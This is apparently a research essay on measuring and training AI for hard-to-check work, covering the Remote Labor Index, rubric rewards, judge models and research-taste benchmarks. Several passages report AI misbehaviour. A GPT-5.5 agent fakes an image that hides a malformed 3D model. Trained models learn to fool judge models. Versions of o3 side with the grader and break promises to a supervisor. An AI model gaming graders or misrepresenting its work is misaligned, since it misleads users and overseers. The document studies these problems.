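The Remote Labor Index (RLI) measures AI progress on work that no program can grade. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, developed it with Scale Labs, part of the data company Scale AI. Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* describes a benchmark of 240 real freelance projects, including animations, floor plans, product designs and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Three evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's and vote on whether a reasonable client would accept it. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

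| Date | Best-scoring agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July figure comes from the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*. *AI打工大排行* (新智元, 2026) reports that it was originally 16.1% because US export controls had interrupted the evaluation after 218 projects. The November figure comes from *The Looming Labor Cliff* (Hinchcliffe, 2026), which takes it from Anthropic's published comparisons. The next best model in those comparisons, Claude Opus 5.5, scored about 21.3%.

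A sixteenfold rise in about a year is evidence against the idea that AI improves quickly only where programs can check the answers. But part of the rise came from running the agents under better conditions. At launch, each agent could spend up to $30 on a project. In July the limit was $50, or $150 for Fable 5, and the agents had better tools and up to 24 hours. The evaluators also added a second agent that reviewed each piece of work as a demanding client would and sent it back for revision. The reviews improved the results even though they were only one model's judgment of another's work.

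Replacing the human evaluators with a model worked much less well. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge and adjusted it until its overall pass rate for four older models matched the human rate of 3.3%. The judge then passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, compared with 6.25% for human evaluators, and 18.8% of Opus 4.8's, compared with 8.33%. It still ranked the models in roughly the right order. Such a judge can miss problems like the one in a GPT-5.5 bathroom redesign, where GPT-5.5 used an image generator to fake an attractive picture of the room, but its actual 3D model was crude and malformed. To catch this, an evaluator has to open the 3D file in the right program and inspect it.

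### Other explanations for the gap

Mathematics and freelance design differ in more than how easily people can check them. When Scale Labs analysed the projects that the first RLI agents failed, 35.7% had incomplete work, such as missing files or videos that stopped early, and 17.6% had technical faults, such as corrupt or empty files. A program could detect many of these failures. Scale AI's 2026 conference talk *New Frontier of AI* gives the usual account, that AI has improved rapidly where work is easy to check and much less in areas such as research planning and strategic decisions, but it also attributes 70–80% of failures by agents that work with images to visual perception. An agent that can't perceive its own drawings accurately would get a low RLI score even if every project had an automatic check.

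Computer-use tasks are a useful comparison because they often end in a state that a program can check. Clark reports in *Import AI 464* that the best scores on OSWorld, a benchmark of short computer tasks, rose from about 30% in July 2025 to about 75% in June 2026. That rise of about 45 percentage points in 11 months was not much faster than the RLI's rise of 39 points in just over a year. On OSWorld 2.0, where the median task takes a person about 1.6 hours, the best agent completed only 20.6% of tasks. Its designers required every task to have a final state they could score, so a lack of checks can't explain the low result.

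Developers' priorities probably matter too, since software companies pay well for coding tools and difficult mathematics attracts attention. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that GPT-6 Astra scored 170 on Epoch AI's mathematics index and 164 on its software index, where Claude Fable 5.1 scored 167. Both fields have good automatic checks, so something else must account for any real difference, such as what each company chose to train on. The difference is small, however, and priorities depend partly on checks, because a company has good reason to spend its computing budget on a field where training works.

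Richer training text is a less convincing explanation. The internet has huge amounts of business advice and political commentary as well as code, but it mostly lacks a reliable record of which advice was right, which is again a problem of checking. The explanation works better for 3D models and video editing, where text can teach a language model only part of the job. However, few people can have written about packing 11 hexagons into a larger one, and a system that could score its guesses still made progress on that problem.

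### What benchmarks leave out

Wei supports his law by noting that most benchmarks have been easy to verify and that AI has solved most of them. He adds that virtually every popular benchmark of the past ten years had the first four of his five properties. This weakens his argument, because it leaves no group of hard-to-check benchmarks for comparison. Without one, AI's quick improvement at checkable tasks isn't evidence that it has improved slowly at other tasks.

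Leaving hard-to-grade tasks out of a benchmark can overstate a model's ability and also hide its progress. Suppose 60% of a release manager's tasks have automatic checks, and a model does 90% of those well but only 30% of the others. Its score on a benchmark built from the checkable tasks would be 90%, although it can handle only 66% of the job. If the model then improved to 60% on the other tasks, it could handle 78% of the job, but its benchmark score would still be 90%.

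Epoch AI tried to avoid this problem by testing models on its own staff's regular work, including graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, scored 65% on average against the organisation's rubrics. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. Two of the six had the highest scores on Epoch AI's general capabilities index, so in late 2026 even models that led on benchmarks could fall short at ordinary office work.

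The RLI also excludes projects that need direct contact with a client or a long period of evaluation, such as improving a website's position in search results. *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026) adds that the RLI's tasks are well defined and fairly self-contained. The evaluators agree with one another 94.4% of the time, which suggests that people can supervise this work reasonably well. Neither the release memo nor advice on a treaty would qualify for the RLI.

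The difficulty of a task for AI is usually measured by how long it takes people, as in METR's time horizon. This works fairly well for software, but on the RLI, success doesn't fall as projects get longer. Agents can finish in minutes some digital art that would take a person hours, but they can't transcribe music that a skilled musician can write down quickly.

### Progress that a pass-or-fail score hides

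The 12-model experiment mentioned earlier, which a researcher published in August 2026, shows how a strict standard can hide improvement. The researcher asked each model to reproduce a 2018 experiment on AI debate. In the 2018 experiment, a small neural network learns to recognise a handwritten digit from only six of its pixels. Two programs take turns revealing pixels, one arguing for the true digit and the other for a false one. The researcher listed 14 requirements for a correct reproduction and gave each model three attempts.

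GPT-3 soon drifted off task. GPT-4 Turbo left placeholders for the difficult parts. OpenAI's o1 was the first to build a working debate with a real search through possible moves, in one of its three attempts. Its successors came close but made subtle mistakes, such as leaving out a minus sign, which made the two debaters cooperate instead of compete. Most attempts from GPT-5 onwards succeeded, including all three by GPT-5.6. Almost every attempt before GPT-5 failed overall, but the number of requirements met had been rising since GPT-3.5.

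Arithmetic explains much of this. Suppose a model has the same, independent chance of meeting each of the 14 requirements.

| Chance of meeting each requirement | Average number met | Chance of meeting all 14 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 7.0 | 0.006% |
| 80% | 11.2 | 4% |
| 90% | 12.6 | 23% |
| 95% | 13.3 | 49% |
| 99% | 13.9 | 87% |

Going from 50% to 80% is a large improvement, but someone who looks only at complete successes will barely notice it. Going from 80% to 95% then looks like a sudden breakthrough. Similarly, when Scale Labs had people compare agents' work on the RLI side by side, newer models ranked steadily higher while almost none of the work was good enough for a client. On OSWorld 2.0, the agent that completed 20.6% of the tasks scored 54.8% when partial work counted. The underlying skill may therefore have grown much more steadily than the RLI's recent jump from 15.8% to 41.3%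 suggests.

The experiment covers one task, which has a published method and a known result. Later models may also have seen more discussion of the original paper during training. The experiment provides little evidence about choosing research directions or advising a minister, where nobody could write a list like the experiment's 14 requirements even after seeing excellent work.

### Whether the gap is closing

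The gap is closing for work that people can grade in a few hours. Changes in budgets and tools probably explain only part of the rise in RLI scores, and some of the original gap was an artefact of strict pass marks and agents that handled images and files badly. Forecasts that treat AI's poor record on such work as permanent already look wrong.

This helps the optimists with premise 3, but less than it seems. They need models to learn important work from tasks with automatic checks, and the RLI doesn't show how the models learned to design rings and edit videos. Practice at mathematics and code may have carried over. Developers may also have trained the models on people's ratings of similar designs and videos. If so, the progress came from human approval, and the models had the same opportunities to exploit raters as before.

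There is no comparable trend to extrapolate for the release memo or a national reform. If the gap lasts for such work, skill from checkable tasks will not have carried over far enough, and the optimists will need new ways to check it. If the gap is an artefact of measurement, models may already be better at strategy than anyone can show, but a manager who can't recognise the improvement has no more reason to trust the memo.

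The remaining part of the gap may also be the hardest to close. Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, finds that the model still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks, but no longer through simple errors or made-up facts, so its weaknesses are harder to describe. A developer can write a check for a missing file in an afternoon, but doesn't know what to check for when even an experienced user struggles to describe the weakness.

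## Training on tasks that have no answer key

Developers can train a model on work like the release memo even though it can't be checked automatically. They can list what a good memo contains and have a judge model score each attempt against the list. Or they can train the model on mathematics and code and rely on the gains generalising to memos. Premise 3 of the optimistic argument holds only if at least one of these methods works on tasks that people judge badly.

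### How a rubric becomes a reward

A rubric splits the quality of an answer into separate criteria, each with a weight. In the most fine-grained rubrics, which Chen, Han and colleagues (2026) call "atomic" in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, every criterion is a yes-or-no question. The judge model reads the request, the answer and a criterion, and returns 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it doesn't. Plesner and colleagues give a common formula for combining the verdicts:

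reward = sum of (weight × verdict) / sum of the positive weights

Negative weights penalise things a good answer avoids. An answer that meets every positive criterion and no negative one gets a reward of 1.

Suppose a man who takes warfarin, a drug that prevents blood clots, asks what he can take for a sore knee. A doctor writes four criteria, and the model produces two answers. Answer A warns that some painkillers interact with warfarin, explains when to see a doctor and recommends ibuprofen. Answer B gives the same warning and recommends a short course of paracetamol, but doesn't explain when to see a doctor.

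| Criterion | Weight | Answer A | Answer B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warns that some painkillers interact with warfarin | +5 | 1 | 1 |
| Says when to see a doctor | +3 | 1 | 0 |
| Uses plain language | +2 | 1 | 1 |
| Tells the patient to stop taking warfarin | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| **Reward** | | 10/10 = 1.0 | 7/10 = 0.7 |

Taking ibuprofen with warfarin can cause serious bleeding, so answer A, which got the perfect score, is the dangerous one. The judge model made no mistakes, but the doctor didn't think to include a criterion about which painkiller the answer recommends. If these were the only two answers in a group, group relative policy optimisation would give A an advantage of +1 and B −1, and the model would become more likely to recommend ibuprofen. Once someone notices, the doctor can add a criterion with a weight of −8 for recommending ibuprofen or a similar drug, which cuts A's reward to 0.2.

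A weighted sum also lets an answer make up for a serious failure by doing well on minor points. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by marking some criteria as essential and setting the reward to zero if an answer fails any of them. For criteria that a program can check, a language model finds a value in the answer, such as a time or a number, and a program compares it with the correct value, which the model never sees. In the knee example, a program could compare the recommended dose with the permitted maximum.

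Yu and colleagues forbid asking the language model whether the answer is right and then having the program confirm that it said yes. That check would look automatic but would still depend on a model's judgment. On 15 benchmarks of questions about images, their method scored 0.8 to 1.7 points higher on average than training on checks of the final answer alone.

### Results on stories and health advice

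Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Curriculum RL*, used a model's judgment of its own work as the reward. They first had a small model, Qwen3-4B, write several stories for the same prompt and choose the best by comparing them in pairs. GPT-5.2 judged the chosen stories better than the model's usual ones, and the advantage grew with the number of stories to choose from. The model could therefore pick out stories that were better than those it usually wrote.

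During training, a frozen copy of the model compares the stories in a group on one criterion at a time. A story's reward is the fraction of the other stories it beats. Every 100 steps, the researchers add a criterion. The newest criterion gets half the total weight, and the older ones share the rest.

The rubric changes because models learn to exploit a fixed one. Training on scores from a fixed rubric steadily raised the reward, but the stories did not consistently improve. Training on a single criterion, such as plot coherence, kept improving that criterion, but the stories' overall quality peaked at around step 100 and then fell. With the changing rubric, the model was still improving after 1,000 steps.

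GPT-5.2 preferred the trained model's stories to the untrained model's in 73.9% of comparisons, and three professional annotators, who each judged 500 pairs, did so in 70.5%. These figures measure improvement over a weak starting point, and the trained model still lost 72% of its comparisons with a larger model from the same family. The result also depended on the scoring method. Claude 4.5 Opus preferred the trained model's stories in 59.2% of direct comparisons, but gave them a slightly lower average score than the untrained model's when it used a rubric.

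The same method raised the model's score on HealthBench, a benchmark of health conversations, by 14.6%, compared with 8.3% for a fixed rubric. But Motwani and colleagues built their 13 training criteria from HealthBench's own rubrics, so some of the gain may come from learning the benchmark's criteria, along with any omission in them like the doctor's.

A reference answer gives the judge something to compare with. In *References Improve LLM Alignment in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026) had 11 open models pick the better of two answers and measured how often they agreed with people. The models agreed with people 73.7% of the time without a reference and 79.1% of the time when they also saw a reference answer, usually by the stronger model GPT-4o, and instructions for using it. The researchers then trained models on the models' own judgments. Models that judged with references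 from DeepSeek-V3 scored 5.3 points higher on AlpacaEval, and 3.6 points higher on a similar benchmark, than models that judged without references.

This method needs a person or a stronger model who can already write a good answer. A reference for the release memo would be another memo, and its author might have chosen the wrong day. Rewarding answers for resembling the reference would then teach the model to repeat the mistake.

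Benchmarks like AlpacaEval also use language models as judges, and a trained model can learn to fool those judges too. *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes small models trained against judges that reason before giving a score. One 8-billion-parameter model got very high scores from a much larger judge not used directly in its training. On the creative-writing part of a public benchmark, it beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time. When the researchers read its outputs, they found that it had learned a general way to get high scores from judge models without doing what the user had asked. They had already added instructions to the judges' prompt to guard against such tricks.

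If Liu and colleagues had looked only at the scores, they would have reported a great success. This makes the 70.5% that Motwani and colleagues got from annotators more convincing than any of the scores they got from judge models. Readers are also well placed to judge a short story, since a story they enjoy has largely done its job, whereas a manager can prefer a memo that gives bad advice.

### Where people still have to judge

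Training of this kind uses far fewer human ratings than RLHF, but people still decide what a high score means. They choose the criteria and their weights, supply many of the preferences that judge models learn from, and decide which benchmark counts as evidence of success. A gap in any of these affects every answer the model writes.

Putting the human judgment into a rubric has advantages. A hospital can ask several specialists to debate 13 criteria for a month, but no one can give that much attention to each of 100,000 answers. In one part of HealthBench, several medical professionals independently validated the criteria. Anyone can also inspect a written rubric and propose a correction.

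In medicine, the specialists can also use clinical trials and records of harm to decide what belongs on the list. The doctor could correct the knee rubric because researchers had already established that ibuprofen is dangerous with warfarin. Release managers could agree that a memo should estimate the risk of an outage, compare two dates and explain how to reverse the decision. But a memo could meet all three criteria and still recommend the wrong day, and the managers would have no comparable evidence for finding the missing criterion.

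### How accurate a judge model has to be

If a judge model's verdicts determine the reward, a more accurate judge should train a better model. Plesner and colleagues tested this with over 11,000 hours of computing on H100 chips. They screened 52 judge models and used 12 of them to train small Qwen3 models on medical, legal and financial questions. They then measured how closely each training judge agreed with three reference judges, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5. Their measure was F1, a score from 0 to 1 that penalizes both wrongly passed and wrongly failed criteria. The reference judges also scored the trained models.

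A model's agreement with the reference judges only roughly predicted the scores of the models trained with it. On the harder medical questions, Gemma 4 31B had an agreement of 0.83 and Gemma 4 26B had 0.76, but the 8-billion-parameter models trained with them both scored 0.34. On the full medical set, the model trained with GPT oss 20B scored 0.37 and the one trained with Grok 4.20 scored 0.46, even though GPT oss 20B agreed more closely with the reference judges.

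Training with a very inaccurate judge could make a model worse. LFM2 24B, whose agreement was 0.54, left a 1.7-billion-parameter model well below its starting point, though it improved the 8-billion-parameter model on the harder questions. Training with Qwen3 8B as the judge also lowered scores, despite its moderate agreement of about 0.76.

Grading 1,000 medical tasks cost $133.20 with Claude Opus 4.6 and 45 cents with Gemma 4 26B. Across all three subjects, models trained with Gemma 4 26B scored on average one point out of 100 below those trained with the best judge in each comparison. An even cheaper rule was to choose the least expensive judge that matched at least 80% of the reference verdicts. Models trained this way scored on average 2.7 points below those trained with the best judge, but on the full medical set they achieved only 46% of the improvement that the best judge produced.

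Plesner and colleagues identified both choices after seeing the results, so a developer who had to choose in advance might do worse. They didn't repeat runs to measure the effect of chance. They also never trained a model with one of the expensive reference judges, so the experiment can't show that a cheap judge works as well for training. The scores also depend on the reference judges' verdicts. Two human experts found no errors in the 50 Opus verdicts they reviewed, which is reassuring, but the sample is small.

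### Random and systematic errors

A cheap judge can be good enough if its errors are random, because random errors mainly increase the number of scores that training needs. Plesner and colleagues summarise an earlier experiment in which researchers added random errors to the results of unit tests. With error rates of up to 20%, the trained model scored within about one point of what it reached with correct results.

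In one experiment, a mathematics model improved even when its rewards were completely random. Later researchers attributed this to a side effect of the training algorithm and to contaminated data. A rising score is therefore weak evidence that the model learned anything from the judge.

Systematic errors behave differently, because training can make them more common. Suppose the judge in the knee example marks the warfarin criterion as met whenever an answer contains the words "check with your pharmacist", even if the answer never mentions warfarin. Before training, 2% of answers contain the phrase, and half of those lack the warning. The judge is wrong about only 1% of answers, so it looks excellent. But the phrase adds 0.5 to the reward of an answer that lacks the warning, so training makes the phrase more common. If every answer eventually contains it and half still lack the warning, the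 judge is wrong about 50% of them.

A test on a fixed set of answers would have shown 99% accuracy. Yu and colleagues observe that errors in marking fixed answers only add noise, while a systematic error during training gives the model an incentive to exploit it. Plesner and colleagues also measured agreement on fixed answers, and did not test specifically for biases that a model could exploit.

Their training runs were also short, at about 100 steps. The quality of Motwani and colleagues' stories began to fall at roughly that point when training used a single criterion, and Liu and colleagues trained for up to 1,200 steps. Steps in different experiments are not equivalent, but a longer run gives a model more opportunity to find a judge's weaknesses. The results support using a cheap judge for a short run on questions where experts can write good rubrics, but they are much weaker evidence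 about long training on strategic advice.

### Whether skill carries over from checked tasks

Training would not need a rubric for ungraded tasks if skills learned on graded tasks carried over to them. Toner asks how much skill will carry over, which is hard to answer from public information. She reports that adding more code to pre-training data improved models on a range of reasoning problems unrelated to code. But she could not tell whether OpenAI's Deep Research, a tool that researches questions on the web, had benefited in this way. OpenAI had trained it on browsing tasks made for that purpose, so its skill may have come from direct practice.

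Some people in the industry expect extensive spillover from checkable tasks to uncheckable ones. Bowkis and colleagues cite a February 2026 interview with Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, for the suggestion that reinforcement learning on a widening range of mostly checkable tasks will generalise to other areas, including fuzzy tasks that are hard to supervise. Models already write well, for example, even though no program can check whether an essay is good.

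Bowkis and colleagues have a simpler explanation for why models write well. People can give reliable feedback on writing, and developers can train models on human ratings of similar texts or have models criticise their own drafts. Good writing is therefore no reason to expect models to succeed at tasks where human feedback is unreliable. DeepSeek's results for R1 fit this explanation, because the round of training that added preference rewards raised the model's AlpacaEval score far more than its mathematics score.

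Given this objection, writing is poor evidence for spillover, but spillover could still be strong. To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to train copies of the same model, some only on mathematics and others only on ratings of open-ended work. Experts would then compare the copies' answers to open-ended questions without knowing which copy wrote them. Researchers can't make this comparison with commercial models, because developers mix both kinds of training and publish few details.

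Jacob Pfau, a co-author of the Institute paper, has guessed at the size of the effect for closely related tasks. For example, he thinks that training on olympiad mathematics problems to get better at comparing the clarity of two proofs would most likely take 3 to 10 times as many examples as training on clarity directly.

If Pfau is right, spillover between neighbouring tasks could save people a lot of time. People would need about 1,700 hours to rate 10,000 comparisons of proofs at ten minutes each, while a program could grade 100,000 mathematics answers in a small fraction of that time. But Pfau's figure is a guess, and he accepts that some areas need their own training. The release memo is also much further from olympiad mathematics than judging proofs is.

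A developer could choose a closer substitute. Bowkis and colleagues give the example of training a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, in the hope that it learns to design an experiment that reveals whether another model is honest. If the existing tests don't measure honesty well, the model may learn to predict flawed results. The developer also can't tell whether the skill carried over without being able to judge the new experiment.

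One proposal is to study generalisation on tasks that experts can judge and non-experts can't. A developer could train a model using only what non-experts can check, then ask experts how well the skill had transferred. Another option is to use completed research projects whose results appeared after the model's training data ended. Either experiment would measure transfer, although someone would still have to argue that the results apply to tasks that no expert can judge.

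### What else training on checked tasks can teach

A model that scores highly on checked tasks may have learned to do the work or to predict what the grader will reward. As long as the grader rewards what the developers intended, both lead to the same answers. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) calls a model reward-seeking to the extent that its beliefs about the grader guide its behaviour.

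They measured this by changing those beliefs. They took versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in a reinforcement learning run without safety training, and made two copies of each. They trained one copy on invented documents in which the grader rewards finishing the task and company leaders prefer honesty, and the other on documents with these preferences swapped. Both copies then faced a coding task that they could complete only by breaking a promise to a supervisor.

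| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded completion | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded honesty | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The leaders wanted honesty whenever the grader wanted completion, so a model that followed its leaders would have shown the opposite pattern. The late version sided with the grader, sometimes after acknowledging the conflict in its reasoning. Across 14 coding evaluations, later versions also sided more with the grader on trivial matters such as which quotation marks to use. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and company leaders, the results changed comparatively little during training, so the models had become more responsive to graders in particular.

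These versions of o3 lacked the safety training that a released model gets, so the rates don't describe a product. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried the method on Olmo 3 during a training course and did not find the effect. Olmo 3 is an open model with published versions from before and after training on verifiable rewards. This is a single small replication, but it suggests that verifiable rewards don't always make a model reward-seeking.

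A habit can spread in training even if the reward doesn't depend on it. Suppose 50 of a model's 100 attempts pass, and the model thinks about the grader in 20 of the passing attempts and 10 of the failing ones. If training made the model imitate only its passing attempts, the share of attempts in which it thinks about the grader would rise from 30% to 40%. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) demonstrates this effect in a simple simulation. Traits that correlated with reward became more common, although the reward formula didn't include them, and negatively correlated traits became rarer. Traits that never appeared in an attempt could not spread.

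Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by Teun van der Weij and colleagues from four organisations, develops a mathematical framework for measuring these pressures. More varied training may be one of them. *Physics of RL* uses a toy mathematical model to explore the hypothesis that it makes reward-seeking more likely to emerge. Suppose a developer spends 10,000 attempts on one kind of task. A trick that works only on that task can earn rewards in all 10,000. If the developer instead spreads the attempts evenly over 100 kinds of task, the trick is useful in only 100 of them, but working out what the grader rewards can still help in all 10,000.

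In the toy model, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate when training is varied enough, even if it is very rare at the start. But careful reasoning and a real effort to do the task are also useful for all 100 kinds of task, so variety should strengthen them too. Optimists about spillover rely on this same mechanism. Which habit becomes dominant probably depends on how often the graders reward something the developers didn't intend, and on how often the model reasons about graders at the start.

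When a model has learned the wrong behavior, developers usually add tasks on which that behavior scores poorly. Højmark and colleagues point out that this may not fix reward-seeking, because a model that correctly predicts what each new grader will reward will score well on the new tasks too. If such a model writes the release memo, the manager is the only grader, and the model has learned to write whatever it expects the manager to approve.

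## Judging research ideas and directions

A laboratory director has to choose a research project before anyone has done the work, just as the manager has to judge the release memo before the sales weekend. Skill at choosing projects is part of what researchers call research taste. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) divides research taste into picking problems worth solving, designing experiments and interpreting the results.

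Suppose the software company can fund only one research project this year. One team wants to predict outages and another wants to find security holes. If the research director chooses the outage project, the team must decide which experiments to run and whether a fall in missed outages from 12 to 9 is progress or luck. A program can score the predictions against the company's records, but it can't score the decision to study outages instead of security holes, because the projects have different aims and the company will carry out only one.

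People who test research taste have mostly used three yardsticks.

| Yardstick | What it measures | When it is available | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realised results | How well an idea works when someone tries it | After the experiment | Whether the problem was worth solving, and how untried ideas would have done |
| Expert agreement | Whether a judge prefers the same ideas as experienced researchers | Before the experiment | Mistakes that the researchers share |
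| Later citations | How often other papers refer to the work | A year or more after publication | Sound work on unfashionable topics, and work that nobody published |

### Experiments on a given problem

TasteVal uses actual results. Jaffe and Sherburn wrote eight tasks in AI development and keep them secret so that models can't learn the answers. They published one task that they left out of the test. In it, the researcher selects 500 million tokens of training text from about 5 billion tokens of unfiltered web pages in nine languages. A program measures how well a small model trained on that selection predicts other text.

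The model being tested only describes experiments and interprets the results. A separate coding agent, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes and runs the code. Each attempt gets 40 hours of computing on one H100 chip and at most 120 hours in total. Jaffe and Sherburn recruited 24 human experts, at least two per task, who worked with the same limits and coding agent. The best human attempt at each task set the standard.

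The main measure is how efficiently a researcher uses computing time. If the best expert reaches a certain score after 40 hours and a model reaches it after 20, the model is twice as efficient. On average, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the best experts, with a 95% interval of 1.15 to 4.37. The interval is wide mainly because results differed greatly between tasks. Opus 5.5 refused one of the eight tasks, but comparing everyone on the other seven gives almost the same figure. An attempt cost an average of $282 for Opus 5.5 and $9,123 for an expert, including salary.

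The efficiency of the best models has doubled about every three months since December 2025. The quality of their final results, relative to the experts', has doubled only about every 14.6 months and shows no sign of speeding up. The recent improvement is therefore mostly in how quickly models reach a good result.

This is good evidence that AI can design experiments well when someone else supplies the problem and a way to measure success. Jaffe and Sherburn chose tasks that are easy to check, and scoring usually takes less than ten minutes. To test how much easy checking helps, they withheld the scores and the scoring method on four tasks. Claude Opus 5.0's efficiency fell from 1.12 times the experts' to 0.54 times. Four tasks are too few to rule out chance. The experts could also still see their scores, so 0.54 probably understates how the model would compare with experts under the same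 conditions.

Without the scores, the models built their own tests. Opus 5.0 often used public data that resembled what it guessed the hidden test contained. Opus 4.5 mostly set aside some of its training data, and these tests often predicted the real scores poorly. Most researchers face this difficulty because new problems rarely come with a reliable measure of progress.

Jaffe and Sherburn also had an AI model classify 540 of the models' submissions to look for inventions. It found none with a component that was new to the research literature. The experts' submissions contained none either: 72% of them combined known components, 8% changed one, and the rest followed existing recipes. The tasks seem to reward skilled adaptation, so they are a poor test of whether a model could invent something if the problem required it.

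### Reading the results

Models were worse than the experts at deciding whether a result meant anything. In the transcripts that Jaffe and Sherburn read, the experts with the strongest attempts first measured how much the score varied between repeated runs, and later ignored any single-run improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1 rarely repeated an experiment to check the result.

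Suppose the scores of identical runs vary with a standard deviation of one point. The difference between two runs then has a standard deviation of about 1.41 points, so 29% of changes that do nothing will appear to improve the score by at least 0.8 points. A researcher who accepts every such improvement will soon be building on several changes that do nothing.

Repeating the run exposes this mistake, so this part of taste is unusually easy to check. A program can also score predictions of what an experiment will find. Jaffe and Sherburn asked models to predict the results of 1,173 experiments from their descriptions and the scores of earlier experiments in the same attempt. The models' error is about halfway between the error from predicting that the last score will repeat and the lowest error that random variation allows. A developer with a large archive of old experiments could use the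 accuracy of such predictions as a verifiable reward.

But predicting a score accurately is only part of interpreting a result. The team at the software company might correctly conclude that its method misses fewer outages, then wrongly conclude that it has found what causes them.

### What researchers agree on

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tests whether models can judge proposals for AI safety research by checking whether they prefer the same proposals as expert researchers. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals, and ten safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5. Four researchers read each proposal alone, then discussed their scores in pairs and revised them.

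Before the discussions, researchers agreed 53% of the time on which of two proposals was better, close to the 50% expected by chance. To get clearer answers, Baig and colleagues kept only comparisons in which a researcher felt strongly confident after the discussion and scored the proposals at least two points apart. They also limited how often any proposal could appear. This left 92 pairs, on which they estimate that other researchers would agree with the chosen answer 77% of the time.

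Discussion alone did not produce this improvement. After discussion, agreement with researchers outside it was 49% across all levels of confidence. It reached 68% only among judgments made with strong confidence, and 77% when those judgments were also limited to the two-point gap. The 77% describes the choices that researchers found clearest, and a director choosing between two serious proposals will often face a harder choice.

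Low agreement makes it difficult to say what a correct answer would be. Suppose one proposal in each pair really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability p. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong:

agreement = p² + (1 − p)²

Agreement of 53% corresponds to p = 0.62, and 77% to p = 0.87. On this assumption, even a judge who was always right would match the researchers' answers in the final test only 87% of the time. But 53% is also close to the rate expected if neither proposal were better and researchers chose by personal preference. High agreement doesn't guarantee a correct answer, because researchers may share a mistake, as physicists did about the aether.

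The recorded discussions help explain the disagreements. In 17% of cases, one researcher had misread the proposal, and in 9%, one didn't know about relevant earlier work. In 23%, the researchers had different expectations about the facts, such as how well a technique would work in new situations. In 21%, they differed over how to weigh importance, novelty and the chance of success. Careful reading can correct a misreading, and an experiment can often settle a disagreement about a technique, but no experiment can settle how much novelty should count.

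The best model, Claude Fable 5, matched the researchers' answers 60% of the time. The margin of error is about ten percentage points, so its score is barely distinguishable from chance, and the other models did no better than chance. Part of the shortfall may come from how models read the instructions. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, which implies it got only about a quarter of the other 18 right. On those 18, models tended to favour the proposal that better answered the question, although the instructions told them not to focus on that.

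The human standard is also modest. Researchers had 90 minutes to assess 15 proposals on their own, or six minutes each, before discussing them. The models had no discussion stage. A fairer test would give both sides time to check earlier work and argue about it, as a director would want before committing a year of funding.

Reviewers still disagree when they have more time and a finished paper. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees review the same papers in 2014 and again in 2021. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis et al., 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and that a second review would have rejected about half of the accepted papers. Reviewers can agree about very bad papers but are much less reliable at choosing among the good ones, which is where a director most needs help.

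### Citations as a measure of good ideas

Using citations removes the need for a panel of experts, because they show which papers thousands of researchers found useful. TastyBench, which Jaffe and Sherburn place among the tests that rank completed papers, takes this approach. It ranks 38 papers from early 2024 about reinforcement learning for language models by how quickly they gained citations over 15 months. Models read summaries of the methods, without the results, and chose between the two papers in each pair. Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1 all did poorly, but these models date from 2025, so the result is out of date as a measure of what AI can do.

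Judging research by citations has more lasting problems. A paper can gain citations because its topic is fashionable, its authors are famous or many people want to criticise it. A method that other researchers can easily reuse gains citations faster than an equally important negative result. TastyBench also drew only on papers with at least 20 citations, which excluded most of the failures that a director would want to avoid.

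A model rewarded for predicted citations could exploit the difference between popularity and value by proposing whatever topic was already attracting the most papers.

### Ideas before and after someone tries them

Experts' opinions of an idea can change once someone carries it out. Baig and colleagues cite two experiments by Chenglei Si and colleagues that tested this. In 2024, reviewers rated an AI model's research ideas as more novel than human experts' ideas. For *The Ideation–Execution Gap* (2025), researchers carried out randomly assigned ideas from both groups, and reviewers scored the finished projects without knowing who had proposed them. Scores fell more for the AI's ideas than for the human ideas, and the human ideas scored higher on several measures.

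The AI models in these experiments are now old, so their results tell us little about current models. The reviewers' mistake still matters because it favoured the AI's ideas, and a model trained on ratings can learn to exploit such a bias. Paying people to carry out every idea would have corrected the ratings, but it would have been far more expensive.

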